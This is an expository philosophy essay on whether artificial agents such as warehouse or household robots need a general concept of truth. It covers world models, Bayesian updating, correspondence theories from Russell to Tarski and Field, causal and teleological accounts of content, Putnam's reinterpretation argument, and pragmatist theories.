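# Whether an artificial agent needs a general concept of truth

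## What would it mean for an artificial agent to have a concept of truth?

A concept of truth is the general idea that a belief can match the world or fail to match it. Most adults have this concept and use it, for instance, when they say that half of what they learned at school turned out to be false. Having true beliefs is different and much more common. A cat that waits by the kitchen door at six because food appears there at six has a true belief, but presumably no concept of truth. Similarly, a machine that finds its way around a warehouse needs true beliefs about where the shelves are. Whether it also needs a concept of truth is less obvious, and depends largely on what "concept" and "need" mean.

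### Agents, beliefs and world models

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Computer scientists usually describe an agent by its policy, the rule that determines its next action from what it has encountered so far. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a policy that maps histories and goals to actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses nearly the same definition but lets the policy give a probability for each action. A warehouse robot fits both definitions, and so does a language model that operates a computer. An enormous lookup table would also fit, because neither definition specifies how the agent works internally.

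A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. AI researchers often use the word for any internal pattern of activity, but Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves it for patterns that stand for something else, such as Paris, cats, or happiness. A representation can misdescribe what it stands for, as a mental image of George Washington with dreadlocks does (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Mental Representation*).

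A belief is a representation of how things are that an agent relies on when it acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a hypothetical robot that stores, in machine language, a sentence meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O. On the most common philosophical account, the robot believes this only if the sentence is ready for use, so that the robot retrieves it to work out an answer when someone asks what water is made of. The same sentence in a file that the robot never opens would not be a belief. Beliefs need not resemble sentences (a stored map can serve the same purpose), and they come in degrees, which philosophers call credences.

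Dispositionalists deny that beliefs are things stored inside an agent. They hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as though it were so, whatever the agent's internal workings. This view blurs the distinction between behaving well and having accurate beliefs, whereas the definition above treats beliefs as stored inside the agent. Some people also doubt that a machine can believe anything, since belief seems to require a mind. Chalmers avoids this question by describing AI systems as having "models", "goals" and "probabilities", which play the roles of belief, desire and credence without settling whether the system has a mind. He suggests that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal.

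A world model is an internal model that predicts how the environment changes, including in response to the agent's actions. Richens and colleagues write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the environment passes from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a. They define a world model as any estimate P̂ of these probabilities whose error stays within some bound ε, so that |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε. Other researchers use the term more loosely. Zhu calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and adopts a broad definition that also includes representations of the environment's present state. The belief that it is now daytime could be part of a world model under Zhu's definition, but would only be an input to one under the definition Richens and colleagues give.

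The agents described so far may get things right, but they need not have any idea of getting things right. In *TRUTH*, Asay distinguishes the property of truth, which some thoughts may have and others lack, from the concept of truth, which is part of a thinker's mental equipment. Water was H2O long before anyone had the concept of a molecule, and a belief could likewise be true before its owner had the concept of truth.

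### An isolated AI looks out of the window

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and human rationality, helps to distinguish these things in *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012). He imagines an AI that works alone and never has to argue with anyone. Its designers built it to keep separate accounts of its beliefs and of reality, and never to speak of truth. (A note for modern readers explains that this is a designed system, not a large language model.) When the AI queries its memory about the sky, it correctly retrieves a 98% probability that it is daytime and the sky is clear. Its model of its sensors gives a 99.9% probability that they will detect blue through the window under those conditions. Then someone ships the computer to another continent. The AI expects to see blue through the window, but sees a purple-black night sky.

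Yudkowsky gives the machine no particular job, so suppose it opens a solar panel by day and folds it at night. Its behaviour is successful if it does this at the right times, and a light sensor and a switch would be enough for that on either continent. The machine would represent at most the current brightness and would store no estimate of the time of day. More generally, Zhu says that an agent can learn a policy without an explicit model of the world, though he adds that good decisions often require it to capture some of the world implicitly.

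Whether the machine's memory represents the sky accurately depends on both the memory and the sky. Before the journey, the day is clear and the memory assigns a 98% probability to a clear day, so the representation is accurate. During the journey it becomes inaccurate, although nothing inside the computer changes. If one of two identical copies of the machine were shipped and the other stayed at home, their memories would remain the same, bit for bit, until they observed the sky, but only the copy at home would be right about the sky outside.

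To change its mind at the window, the machine needs only its old probabilities, a model of what its sensors would show under each possibility, and the new reading. Suppose it starts with probabilities of 98% for a clear day and 1% each for night and a cloudy day, and that night always looks purple-black and a cloudy day never does. On a clear day, the sensors show something other than blue at most 0.1% of the time. The machine can then apply Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence. It multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a purple-black reading, which gives at most 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098 for a clear day and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for night. Rescaled to add up to one, these make night at least 91% likely. A second purple-black reading raises the figure to about 99.99% if the sensor's errors are independent. The machine never has to represent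 that it was mistaken, and it can overwrite the old probabilities without keeping a record of them.

Yudkowsky's AI is "surprised but not ontologically confused" because, besides overwriting its mistaken belief, it works out that its memory held a high probability of daytime while it was night outside. To do this, it needs separate models of its memory and the sky. It must distinguish "my sensors will detect blue if it is day" from "my sensors will detect blue if I believe it is day", and it must recognize that writing "night" into memory does not darken the sky. Psychologists test children for the same ability to track belief and fact separately with the Sally-Anne task, in which Sally hides a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Asked where Sally will look, children under four typically name the box, where the marble is, while older children name the basket,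 where Sally thinks it is.

Yudkowsky points out a limit to this comparison. The machine checks its record of what it believed against what it now believes about the sky, not against the sky itself. If somebody had painted the window black, it would log an error that it had not made.

So far, the machine only catches mistakes about the sky. It could have another routine for its battery ("memory had 80%, the charge was 30%") and another for which doors are locked, and each could catch mismatches well without any connection to the others. A general concept of truth would be a single notion of whether a belief matches the world, which the machine could apply to any of its beliefs, including those on subjects where it has never caught a mistake. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes concepts as recombinable elements of thought, and many theorists follow the philosopher Gareth Evans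 in requiring that a concept combine freely with the thinker's other concepts. By that standard, one good sign that the machine had the general concept would be that it could think "some of what I stored before the journey is now false" without having a particular belief in mind.

Two mechanisms resemble a general concept of truth but probably fall short of it. The first is prediction error, a measure of how far a reading fell from the forecast, which many learning systems can compute for every sensor they have. That makes it general enough, but it compares a forecast with a reading, and unless the system can also connect the error with the belief behind the forecast, it cannot represent that the belief was wrong. The second is what Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, call an internal representation of truth. They look for a way that a language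 model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag in working out what to output. Such a tag could apply to sentences on any subject, but it marks what the model takes to be true, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose it as evidence that the model has beliefs. A model could tag "the sky is blue" as true at night, when the sentence is false, and have no means of representing that the tag might be wrong.

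An agent can thus behave successfully without representing much accurately, represent accurately without tracking its own beliefs, and track them case by case without a general concept of truth. Having the concept doesn't guarantee the rest, either. An agent could understand very well what it is for a belief to be true and still be wrong about nearly everything.

### Three readings of "needs"

The boldest claim is that a concept of truth is logically required for having beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that nothing can believe anything unless it has the concept of belief, and with it a concept of objective truth. If he was right, either the isolated AI already has the concept or what sits in its memory is a number and not a belief. Adina Roskies shows in *Davidson's Master Argument* that the plausibility of his claim depends heavily on what counts as having the concept. On a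 demanding version, it includes the ability to attribute false beliefs to others. The weakest version requires only an understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson treated surprise as the mark of the concept, which suggests that he meant the weakest version, and that is close to tracking belief and fact separately. Roskies argues that if he meant something richer, such as an understanding that truth applies to propositions, his claim would be false, because people have beliefs without that understanding.

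Asay also treats the concept of truth as a logical requirement, but for a different reason. He holds that every thought that can be true or false, even the thought that dogs hate cats, draws on the concept of truth, because the concept is best understood as the ability to have such thoughts. Any agent with beliefs would then have the concept, but only in a minimal sense that comes with its first belief. This leaves open whether the agent needs the general notion that would let it think about its beliefs as true or false. The logical claim therefore depends on whether an agent can hold beliefs and correct its mistakes without that notion.

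Someone could reject the logical claim and still expect every sufficiently successful agent to acquire a concept of truth, because selection or training for success will produce it. Such an agent "must" have the concept in much the sense that an animal that hunts by sight must have decent eyes. Richens and colleagues prove a result of this type: any agent that reliably achieves a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their theorem concerns transition probabilities, so it supports only a claim about accurate representation. Herrmann and Levinstein make the related point that a system whose training never aimed at truth may still track truth as a means to what the training did aim at, much as humans, selected for reproductive fitness, became fairly reliable believers in some domains. On this reading, the questions are whether serving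 many tasks makes perception accurate, whether reaching many goals requires a model of the world, and whether trained language models have acquired a general notion of truth. Even strong evidence of accuracy would not by itself settle the last question.

The most modest claim is that an agent does better with the concept than without it. To assess it, we would compare two agents that are otherwise alike, and the answer may be a matter of degree. Yudkowsky had this question in mind, which is why his AI works alone. An isolated agent can't use "true" to argue or agree with others, so any remaining benefit has to come from its own thinking. He thinks the concept does have such a benefit, because it helps the agent learn general rules for getting beliefs to match the world. What an agent can do with the concept is relevant to this claim, and so is whether the concept helps it carry lessons from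 one domain to another. A possible drawback is that an agent that applies the concept to all of its own beliefs may run into contradictions.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Training might produce the concept even though the agent has no use for it, or the concept might be very useful even though no training process ever produces it. The logical claim is the exception, because if it were correct, there would be no believers without the concept to compare with the others. Whichever claim is meant, it also matters what truth is. If a true belief is simply one that leads to success, then the concept of truth is a concept of success, and an agent that already tracks how well its beliefs serve it may have most of what it needs.

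## What makes a belief correspond to the world?

According to the most familiar account of truth, a belief is true when it corresponds to the world, that is, when things are as the belief represents them. This account does not define truth in terms of success. Hardly anyone would object to it stated this briefly, but philosophers disagree about what has to match what, and about what connects a pattern in a computer's memory with one part of the world and not another.

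John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that robot builders have to take a side on this question. In *The correspondence theory is right for robots*, an unfinished note, McCarthy (1983) imagines a robot servant with television cameras for eyes that has to keep track of household supplies and buy more when they run low. Suppose this robot has stored the belief that the milk is in the fridge. That belief is true if the milk is there and false if someone left the carton on the balcony. In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, McCarthy (2006) treats removing false beliefs as an ordinary part of debugging, using examples such as a robot policeman that believes a car is doing 20 mph when it is doing 75. To debug such robots, engineers need the idea of a robot's beliefs matching the facts. Whether or not the robot needs that idea too, there should be some account of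 what the matching consists of.

### Othello's mistake

Russell (1912) gave one of the best-known accounts in *Truth and Falsehood*. He observed that the truth of a belief depends on something outside it. The belief that Charles I died on the scaffold is true because of what happened in 1649, and no amount of conviction or careful thought could make it true that he died in bed. A theory of truth must also allow for false beliefs, and Russell complained that many philosophers had failed to do this.

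Othello falsely believes that Desdemona loves Cassio. Russell held that this belief relates Othello to several things, Desdemona, loving and Cassio, in that order. These exist whether or not she loves Cassio. If the belief instead related Othello to a single thing, Desdemona's love for Cassio, that thing would have to exist, and the belief would then be true. On Russell's account, the belief is true if Desdemona, loving and Cassio also form a complex of their own, in which loving joins Desdemona to Cassio, and false otherwise. The order matters because the belief that Cassio loves Desdemona involves the same things.

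On this account, the robot's belief connects the robot with the milk, the fridge and the relation of being inside something. It is true if that relation really does hold between the milk and the fridge. The robot is no part of this second complex, so believing that the milk is in the fridge does nothing to put it there. (Russell allowed an exception for future events that the believer controls, such as catching a train. The robot's belief that it will buy milk tomorrow is one of these.)

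This account works well for the belief that there is milk in the fridge, but less well for the belief that there is none. Rasmussen (2018), in *Truth, correspondence theory of*, gives the example that there are no hobbits, which is true although it is hard to see what real thing it could correspond to. A shopping robot depends heavily on beliefs like this, since its job is to notice what has run out. Some philosophers reply that these beliefs match negative facts, such as the fact that there is no milk. That saves the theory, but it requires accepting some rather strange facts.

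### Truth for a very small language

Alfred Tarski, a Polish logician, found a way to define truth that doesn't need negative facts. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, sympathized with the formula that a true sentence agrees with reality, but thought it too unclear to serve as a definition. He began instead with a test that any definition has to pass. It must imply that the sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white, and it must imply the corresponding thing for every other sentence of the language. The general pattern is his schema (T):

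X is true if, and only if, p.

Here p stands for a sentence and X for a name of that sentence, such as the sentence in quotation marks. An instance of the schema is less trivial than it looks, because its left side is about words and its right side is about snow. Each instance covers only one sentence, so none defines truth by itself. A full definition would have to combine them all, and most languages have infinitely many sentences.

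His solution was to begin with the simplest expressions and add rules for building up the rest. Suppose the robot stores its beliefs in a language with two names, "m" and "j", and one predicate, "C". It also has a variable, "x", and the logical signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∀x (for every x). An assignment picks one object for "x" to stand for temporarily. The definition then goes as follows:

- "m" denotes the milk, "j" denotes the juice, and "x" denotes whatever the assignment picks.
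- An assignment satisfies "C" followed by a name or variable if, and only if, the thing that the name or variable denotes is cold.
- It satisfies ¬A if, and only if, it does not satisfy A.
- It satisfies A ∧ B if, and only if, it satisfies both A and B.
- It satisfies ∀x A if, and only if, every assignment satisfies A.
- A sentence is true if every assignment satisfies it, and false otherwise.

Suppose a kitchen contains cold milk (m), warm juice (j) and a hot kettle, and C means "is cold". The sentence Cm ∧ ¬Cj is true if every assignment satisfies it. Every assignment satisfies Cm, because the milk is cold. None satisfies Cj, because the juice is warm, so every assignment satisfies ¬Cj and therefore the whole sentence. Someone who had never seen the kitchen could use the rules to work out that the sentence is true if and only if the milk is cold and the juice is not. That is the instance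 of schema (T) for this sentence, so the definition passes Tarski's test here. The definition also doesn't need anything for ¬Cj to correspond to, because ¬Cj is true simply when Cj is not.

Tarski defined truth through satisfaction because the parts of a compound sentence are not always sentences, and he needed a notion that covers those parts too. Suppose that the juice has now spent the afternoon in the fridge. Cm and Cj are both true, but ∀x Cx ("everything is cold") is false, because the assignment that picks the kettle does not satisfy Cx. Checking the sentences that name things would not have revealed this, because the language has no name for the kettle. Cx also has no truth value of its own, because it is not a sentence.

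The definition is written in English and covers sentences in the robot's language. Tarski insisted on two languages because a language that applies "true" to all its own sentences is liable to contradict itself. He didn't claim that his conception of truth was the only right one, and said he wouldn't mind if other theorists decided to call it "frue" instead.

### What Tarski left out

In *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, Field (1972) admired Tarski's rules for "not", "and" and "every", which explain how the truth of a whole sentence depends on what its parts refer to. He objected to Tarski's account of how the parts refer. In the toy definition, the rule for names just pairs "m" with the milk and "j" with the juice. Tarski treated names in real languages the same way. For German, a name denotes a thing if the name is "Frankreich" and the thing is France, or the name is "Deutschland" and the thing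 is Germany, and so on to the end of the list.

Field compared this with valence, the number that chemists use to predict which elements combine and in what proportions. A nineteenth-century chemist could have "defined" valence by listing each element with its number, such as +1 for potassium and −2 for sulphur. The list would have been correct, but it would not have explained what about potassium makes its valence +1. Chemists could explain that only later, by the structure of atoms. Field added that if a list were enough, one could make witchcraft scientifically respectable by listing every witch with her victims.

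Suppose a manufacturer delivers identical robots to two houses, and both have "Cm" in memory. In the first house "m" denotes the carton in that fridge, and in the second it denotes a different carton. One can write a correct list for each house, but the lists don't explain why they differ. To tell whether the second robot is mistaken, an engineer has to know which milk its belief is about. Since the memories are the same, the explanation for the difference has to involve how each memory connects with its surroundings.

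Field hoped for a causal theory of this connection. He later gave up the complaint as he moved towards deflationism, the view that "true" is a device for endorsing and generalising over claims and doesn't name a substantial relation to the world. But the question about the two robots remains even if we don't call it a question about truth.

### Flies, pellets and egg white

Resemblance alone does not seem to determine what a state stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph resembles both equally, but it is a photograph of Judy, apparently because she stood in front of the camera. By the same reasoning, the first robot's "m" denotes the carton in its own fridge because that carton, and not the one across town, affects its cameras.

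The simplest causal theory holds that an internal state means whatever causes it. Let M be the state that a robot's vision system switches on when it sees milk in the fridge. Milk causes M, so M means that there is milk. But a carton of egg white can look much like a milk carton, and in poor light it might switch M on too. The robot would then seem to believe falsely that there is milk. On the simple theory, however, M means "milk or egg white", so the robot is right. A standard example in the literature is a frog that snaps at both flies and small pellets. On the simple theory, its visual state means "fly or pellet", so the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. It is serious because a state that can't be wrong can't really be right either, just as smoke can be a reliable sign of fire without being true.

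The philosopher Dennis Stampe suggested that only the causes that operate under normal conditions count. In good light, egg white doesn't switch M on, so on this view M means milk. But it is unclear why a state that means milk in good light should mean the same in the dark, when different things cause it. The suggestion also doesn't settle which step between the carton and the state M represents. Even in perfect light, milk switches M on by producing a pattern of light on the camera's sensor, so M could equally mean that this pattern is present.

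Jerry Fodor proposed a cleverer test, now known as asymmetric dependence. Egg white switches M on only because the robot mistakes it for milk, so if milk no longer had this effect, egg white wouldn't either. But the robot could learn to spot egg white and still recognize milk, so milk's effect doesn't depend on egg white's. The test therefore gives the intended answer in this case, that M means milk, because it is the cause on which the other depends. A faulty memory chip, though, could switch M on whether or not milk ever did, so not every other cause would depend on milk. The pattern on the sensor is also a problem again. Suppose milk reaches M through a single pattern. If the dairy changed its packaging, milk would stop switching M on, but the old pattern still would. If the pattern lost its effect, milk would too. By Fodor's test, M would then mean the pattern. A robot with many ways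 of recognizing milk avoids this result, but there may then be no single cause on which all the others depend.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the causes that fix a state's meaning from other causes, and their attempts repeatedly risk assuming some meaning from the start.

### What a state is for

Teleosemantics, a family of theories whose best-known proponents include Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, tries to explain false representation as a failure of function. A heart is for pumping, so a heart that fails to pump is a bad one. Similarly, a state misrepresents when it fails to perform its function. These philosophers usually take a thing's function to be whatever past things of its type did that led natural selection, or a similar process, to keep them.

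Dretske's account of representation starts with indication. By his definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state of type R indicates a condition C if C holds and, given R and suitable background conditions, the probability of C is one. A state therefore cannot indicate a condition that does not hold, but it can have the *function* of indicating C and fail to do so, as a fuel gauge does when it sticks at full. Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

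He soon found a difficulty. Some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free mud. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake, but whether it is one depends on the magnets' function. They failed if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured indicating both, because the bacteria found the mud by following the field.

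Millikan looked at how the organism uses the state. In the frog, one system produces the visual state and another, which shoots out the tongue, consumes it. The tongue system exists today because it fed the frog's ancestors, and it fed them when there was food where the visual state indicated. So the state means roughly "frog food here, now". It doesn't represent the pattern of light on the retina, because that pattern didn't feed the ancestors. Pellets aren't food, so a frog that swallows one has misrepresented its surroundings.

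Critics have objected that this makes the contents too specific. A fly doesn't benefit the frog if it is infected or if a crow is nearby, so perhaps the state means "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan replied that the frog's visual system would have to be sensitive to signs of infection and crows before it could have the function of indicating them. An example from Paul Pietroski is harder to dismiss. He imagines creatures called kimu that acquire a state that responds to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at something red. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the trait spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state means that there are no snorf nearby, but the kimu may never have noticed a snorf, and most people would say that they simply see red.

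In the robot, the camera system produces M and the shopping routine consumes it. If M is off, the routine orders milk. The routine's purpose is to keep the household supplied with milk, and it does this only if M is on exactly when there is milk. So M means that there is milk, and it is false if a carton of egg white turns it on when there is no milk.

### Can training supply the function?

That last step largely assumed the robot's functions. If an engineer had written M into the program by hand, M would get its function from the engineer's intentions, as a computer's trackpad does. This can't fully explain how anything comes to have meaning, because the meaning of the engineer's intentions also needs explaining. But engineers rarely build vision systems by hand now. They show the system many examples, score its output, and adjust its internal settings in the direction that would have improved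 the score. Settings survive this process because of what they did, which seems much like selection.

Training usually adjusts one network over and over, whereas natural selection needs a population whose members reproduce. But several defenders of teleosemantics let learning create functions, and Justin Garson has argued that selection only requires a process that keeps some things and discards others, even if it copies nothing, a requirement that training meets.

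One of Fodor's two objections to functions that come from learning is that there is no principled moment at which learning stops and use begins, so it is arbitrary which uses count as mistakes and which as part of the lesson. This matters less for many machines than for children, since a company may freeze a robot's settings on a known date. A robot that kept learning in the home would still face the problem.

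Fodor's other objection is more troublesome. Suppose the training examples included no cartons of egg white, and the day after training, a carton of egg white switches M on. It would have done so the day before, too, so we could conclude that the robot learned to recognize milk or egg white and is now using M correctly. Fodor's point was that if we reply that the trainers wanted it to recognize milk, we bring the teacher's intentions back in.

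A better answer may depend on how the trainers score the agent. If people label each picture, egg white would have counted as an error only because the labelers had milk in mind, and Fodor is right that M gets its meaning from them. If the score instead depends on results, such as whether the tea comes out properly, egg white in the tea would have lowered it no matter what anyone meant by M. Milk kept M in use, just as food kept the frog's visual state in use. Someone still had to choose the score, but shepherds also chose which sheepdogs to breed, and the dogs' eyes presumably still have functions. If the score is the owner's approval, the answer is less clear, because whatever the owner *took* to be milk might have kept M in use.

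Training can also produce something like the kimu. Suppose that in every training kitchen the milk stood in the fridge door, and the robot learned to switch M on whenever something white stood there. This worked because the white thing was milk, so on Millikan's theory M means milk, and a white jug in the door gives the robot a false belief. On a theory that defines M's meaning only by what switches it on, M means "something white in the door". The robot's belief is then true, and the fault lies in the shopping routine. The robot behaves the same way and the milk is missing on both descriptions, so counting a trained system's false beliefs requires choosing between the theories first.

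Some of the meaning of the robot's beliefs comes from people, but this may not matter much for deciding whether the beliefs are true. A road sign, for example, can point the wrong way even though all of its meaning comes from people.

### Maps

M is a single state that is either on or off. But the robot also has to find its way around, and it might use a map to do so. Frank Ramsey called beliefs maps by which we steer, a remark that Artiga (2026) cites when introducing structural representation. In a structural representation, relations among the parts match relations among the things those parts stand for, and the system uses this match to perform a task.

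Suppose the robot's memory contains three nodes, 1, 2 and 3, with a link between 1 and 2 and another between 2 and 3. Let f pair node 1 with the kitchen, 2 with the hall and 3 with the bedroom. The map is accurate if, for every pair of nodes a and b, there is a link between them exactly when there is a door between the rooms f(a) and f(b). Node 2 need not resemble the hall. If the owner bricks up the bedroom door, the link between 2 and 3 becomes wrong but the link between 1 and 2 remains right, so this kind of correspondence comes in degrees, unlike Russell's.

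Structure alone doesn't determine what the three nodes represent, because they match any three things in a row, such as consecutive stops on a bus line. They even match the robot's flat backwards, with node 1 as the bedroom and node 3 as the kitchen, since the links look the same from either end.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea answers this by combining structure with function. He begins with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces reliably across a range of circumstances and that a process such as evolution or learning has stabilized. As Egan explains in discussing the book, an internal state then represents if it meets two further conditions. First, it must correlate with some feature of the environment, or share its structure, in a way the system can exploit for the task. Second, the system must process the state by an algorithm that is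 crucial to performing the task. What the state represents depends on which correlation or correspondence best explains how the system came to succeed. The robot reaches the kitchen from wherever it is by searching the map for a route and turning its wheels accordingly, which works because node 1 corresponds to the kitchen. Neither the backwards match nor the bus line explains the robot's success.

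Shea's account thus covers both M, which correlates with milk, and the map, and it allows training to serve as the stabilizing process. Like other theories that rely on history, it has an odd consequence. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled an exact duplicate of the trained robot, the duplicate would behave just like the original but, at least at first, represent nothing. Artiga raises a separate worry about structural representation, arguing that on any reading of the idea, it is unclear whether it can serve the theoretical purposes its recent supporters have in mind.

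### Stepping outside one's beliefs

Many people feel that there is something hopeless about the correspondence theory, whatever its details. To find out whether a belief corresponds to the facts, we would seem to have to compare it with the facts, but we can only compare it with other beliefs. When the robot checks the fridge, it gets a new camera image and a new belief about the milk. As Rasmussen puts the worry, if truth requires correspondence, then you can't know whether anything is true.

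Russell thought this feeling had helped to drive many philosophers to look for truth in how well beliefs cohere with each other. He had two arguments against them. First, there may be more than one coherent system of beliefs, since an imaginative novelist could invent a past for the world that fits everything we know but never happened. Second, coherence presupposes logic. "This tree is a beech" and "this tree is not a beech" conflict only given the law of contradiction, so that law can't owe its truth to passing the test of coherence. The robot's memories of the milk, the receipt and the shopping list could all agree on a day when the owner has poured the milk down the sink.

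Russell's main reply was that we must distinguish what truth means from how we recognize it. "The milk is in the fridge" could be true even if nobody could find out. This seems right, and it is enough to defend the definition of truth as correspondence. It doesn't show that anyone ever knows anything, and Russell admitted he had no completely satisfactory answer to that question.

Still, an agent that checks its beliefs only against other beliefs can catch errors, because a second look or a different sensor can give a different result. Suppose the camera is wrong about the milk one time in fifty, and so is a scale under the shelf. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only one time in 2,500, so their agreement is evidence about what is in the fridge, even though neither gives the robot direct access to it. The robot can't use this method to rule out a fault that affects all of its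 sensors together. So correspondence doesn't give an agent a test that could replace its ordinary ways of checking, and if the concept of truth is useful, it must be for some other reason.

### The long cryptogram

Hilary Putnam raised a deeper objection, which threatens the idea that there is any single relation of correspondence. Suppose the robot's sentences in the toy language stay the same, but "m" now denotes the juice and "j" the milk. To compensate, let "C" apply to the juice if the milk is cold, to the milk if the juice is cold, and to anything else if that thing is cold. Cm is still true exactly when the milk is cold, because "C" now applies to the juice in just that case. Cj, ∀x Cx and every other sentence of the language are also true in the same circumstances as before. One could shuffle all the objects in the universe in this way, adjust the predicates to fit, and leave every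 true sentence true. So the truth of an agent's beliefs, however many it has, does not determine what they are about.

McCarthy believed nearly the opposite. He claimed that a robot whose interaction with the world is complex enough has an essentially unique interpretation, and complained that many philosophers seem to take the contrary for granted. He compared this to a cryptogram in which each letter stands for another. The cipher "XYZ" could be "cat" or "dog", but a cryptogram of an English sentence usually has only one solution once it is longer than 21 letters, because so few strings of letters form English text.

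Figures like this come from Claude Shannon's theory of information. There are 26! ways to match up the alphabet with itself, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so it takes about 88 bits to specify one. English is redundant, and by a common estimate each letter of the cipher supplies about 3.2 bits towards ruling out wrong solutions, so 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters should be enough. That is somewhat more than 21, but the principle is the same. In a letter, McCarthy (1986) discussed the philosophers' fantasy of a chemistry book that is also a novel in some other language. He thought it about as probable as a philosopher dying because all the air molecules happened to move away from his nose.

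The same letter includes two longer cryptograms that do have a second solution. One is the French sentence "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" ("The prisoner is dead, he said nothing"). The letter m occurs only once and f not at all, so the cipher letter that stands for m could equally stand for f, which changes *mort* ("dead") to *fort* ("strong"). The ambiguity affects only that word, and nothing in the rest of the text resolves it. A robot's beliefs might be similarly ambiguous about things it has never had to tell apart.

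The letter also gives a clue to where Putnam and McCarthy disagree. Shannon's result holds when the key is much shorter than the message. A substitution key is short because it matches up only 26 letters, however long the message is. Putnam's reinterpretations can have keys of any length, because they can pair off objects one by one and adjust each predicate to fit. A key that long could turn a chemistry book into a novel, and more text would not rule out that reading. So McCarthy's argument needs a further premise, that an acceptable interpretation must be reasonably simple or meet some other constraint besides making the beliefs true.

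Causal and teleological theories offer such a constraint. Milk causes the robot to use "m", and the robot's arm picks up the milk when the owner asks for it. An interpretation on which "m" denotes the juice gives every sentence the right truth value but gets the cause of the robot's use of "m" wrong. Putnam anticipated this move and replied that a causal theory of reference is just more theory, whose sentences can be reinterpreted along with the rest. David Lewis and others answered that Putnam had misunderstood the proposal. They argued that "m" denotes the milk because the milk in fact stands in the right causal relation to it, however anyone interprets the word "cause". This answer seems convincing for milk and juice, but it makes McCarthy's claim depend on theories of content that still have the problems with egg white and sensor patterns.

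### Numbers and morals

Those theories also work best for beliefs about things that can affect a camera. The robot may believe that seven is a prime number, or that it would be wrong to read the owner's letters, but neither seven nor wrongness reflects light. Structural accounts may help a little with numbers, since the states of a counter come in the same order as the numbers, whether or not numbers cause anything, but it is much less clear what would help with wrongness.

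Pluralists about truth conclude that different subjects have different kinds of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* describes correspondence as only one ingredient of their view. Crispin Wright, who did most to revive the idea, suggested that truth in some areas might amount to superassertibility. A claim is superassertible if someone could be justified in making it and the justification would survive any amount of further scrutiny. So the belief about the milk could be true because it corresponds to what is in the fridge, and the belief about the letters could be true because it would hold up under any further scrutiny.

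The difficulty is that one argument can combine claims about different subjects. Suppose the robot reasons that reading other people's private letters is wrong, that the paper on the desk is someone's private letter, and that reading it would therefore be wrong. This argument is valid, and valid arguments are supposed to preserve truth. But if the moral premise is true in one way and the premise about the desk in another, which property does the argument preserve? It can't be correspondence, because the moral premise lacks it. If all the true steps share some further property, that property looks like truth, and the others may be unnecessary.

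Michael Lynch replies that truth is one property, but that beliefs can have it in different ways. He defines truth by its role, which is roughly to make a belief correct and worth aiming at in inquiry. Correspondence plays this role for beliefs about the fridge, and something else plays it for beliefs about right and wrong. What all true beliefs share is the property of having something that plays the role. Critics object that this gives up pluralism, because it makes truth a single thing after all. It probably does make truth a single thing, though a pluralist could accept that.

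Tarski's rules let a sentence combine "is a letter" with "is wrong" without specifying why either predicate applies to anything, so an argument that mixes subjects can preserve truth as he defined it. The subjects would then differ in how they answer Field's question of what connects a predicate with the things it applies to. The answer might involve causes and functions for "milk" and something quite different for "wrong". The robot could use one notion of truth for the whole argument about the letter, even if nobody had a single account of what all its words refer to.

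## Is a true belief anything more than one that leads to success?

A robot that has correct beliefs about the milk buys it at the right times, so it is useful for beliefs to correspond to the facts. The American pragmatists thought this usefulness was a large part of what people mean by truth, as well as a benefit of it.

### Peirce and James

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), a scientist and logician, held that to understand a concept we should look at its practical effects. He asked what difference it makes to call a belief true instead of clever or well supported, and answered that true beliefs hold up however long people investigate. In 1878 he described the truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), he later put less weight on fate and unanimity, and wrote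 of what inquiry would find if it could go on forever.

The psychologist and philosopher William James popularized pragmatism but also made it much easier to attack. He wrote in 1907 that truth is "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", although he added that he meant expedient in the long run and on the whole. He also claimed that calling an idea useful because it is true means exactly the same thing as calling it true because it is useful.

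Suppose a patient believes she will recover, and this helps her sleep and keep up her treatment, but she will in fact die of the illness. James, taken at his word, seems to imply that her belief is true as long as it does her good overall. Peirce can say that it is false, because further investigation would overturn it. A machine that scored each of its beliefs by past results could more or less apply James's test, but not Peirce's, because no finite record of results shows how endless inquiry would turn out.

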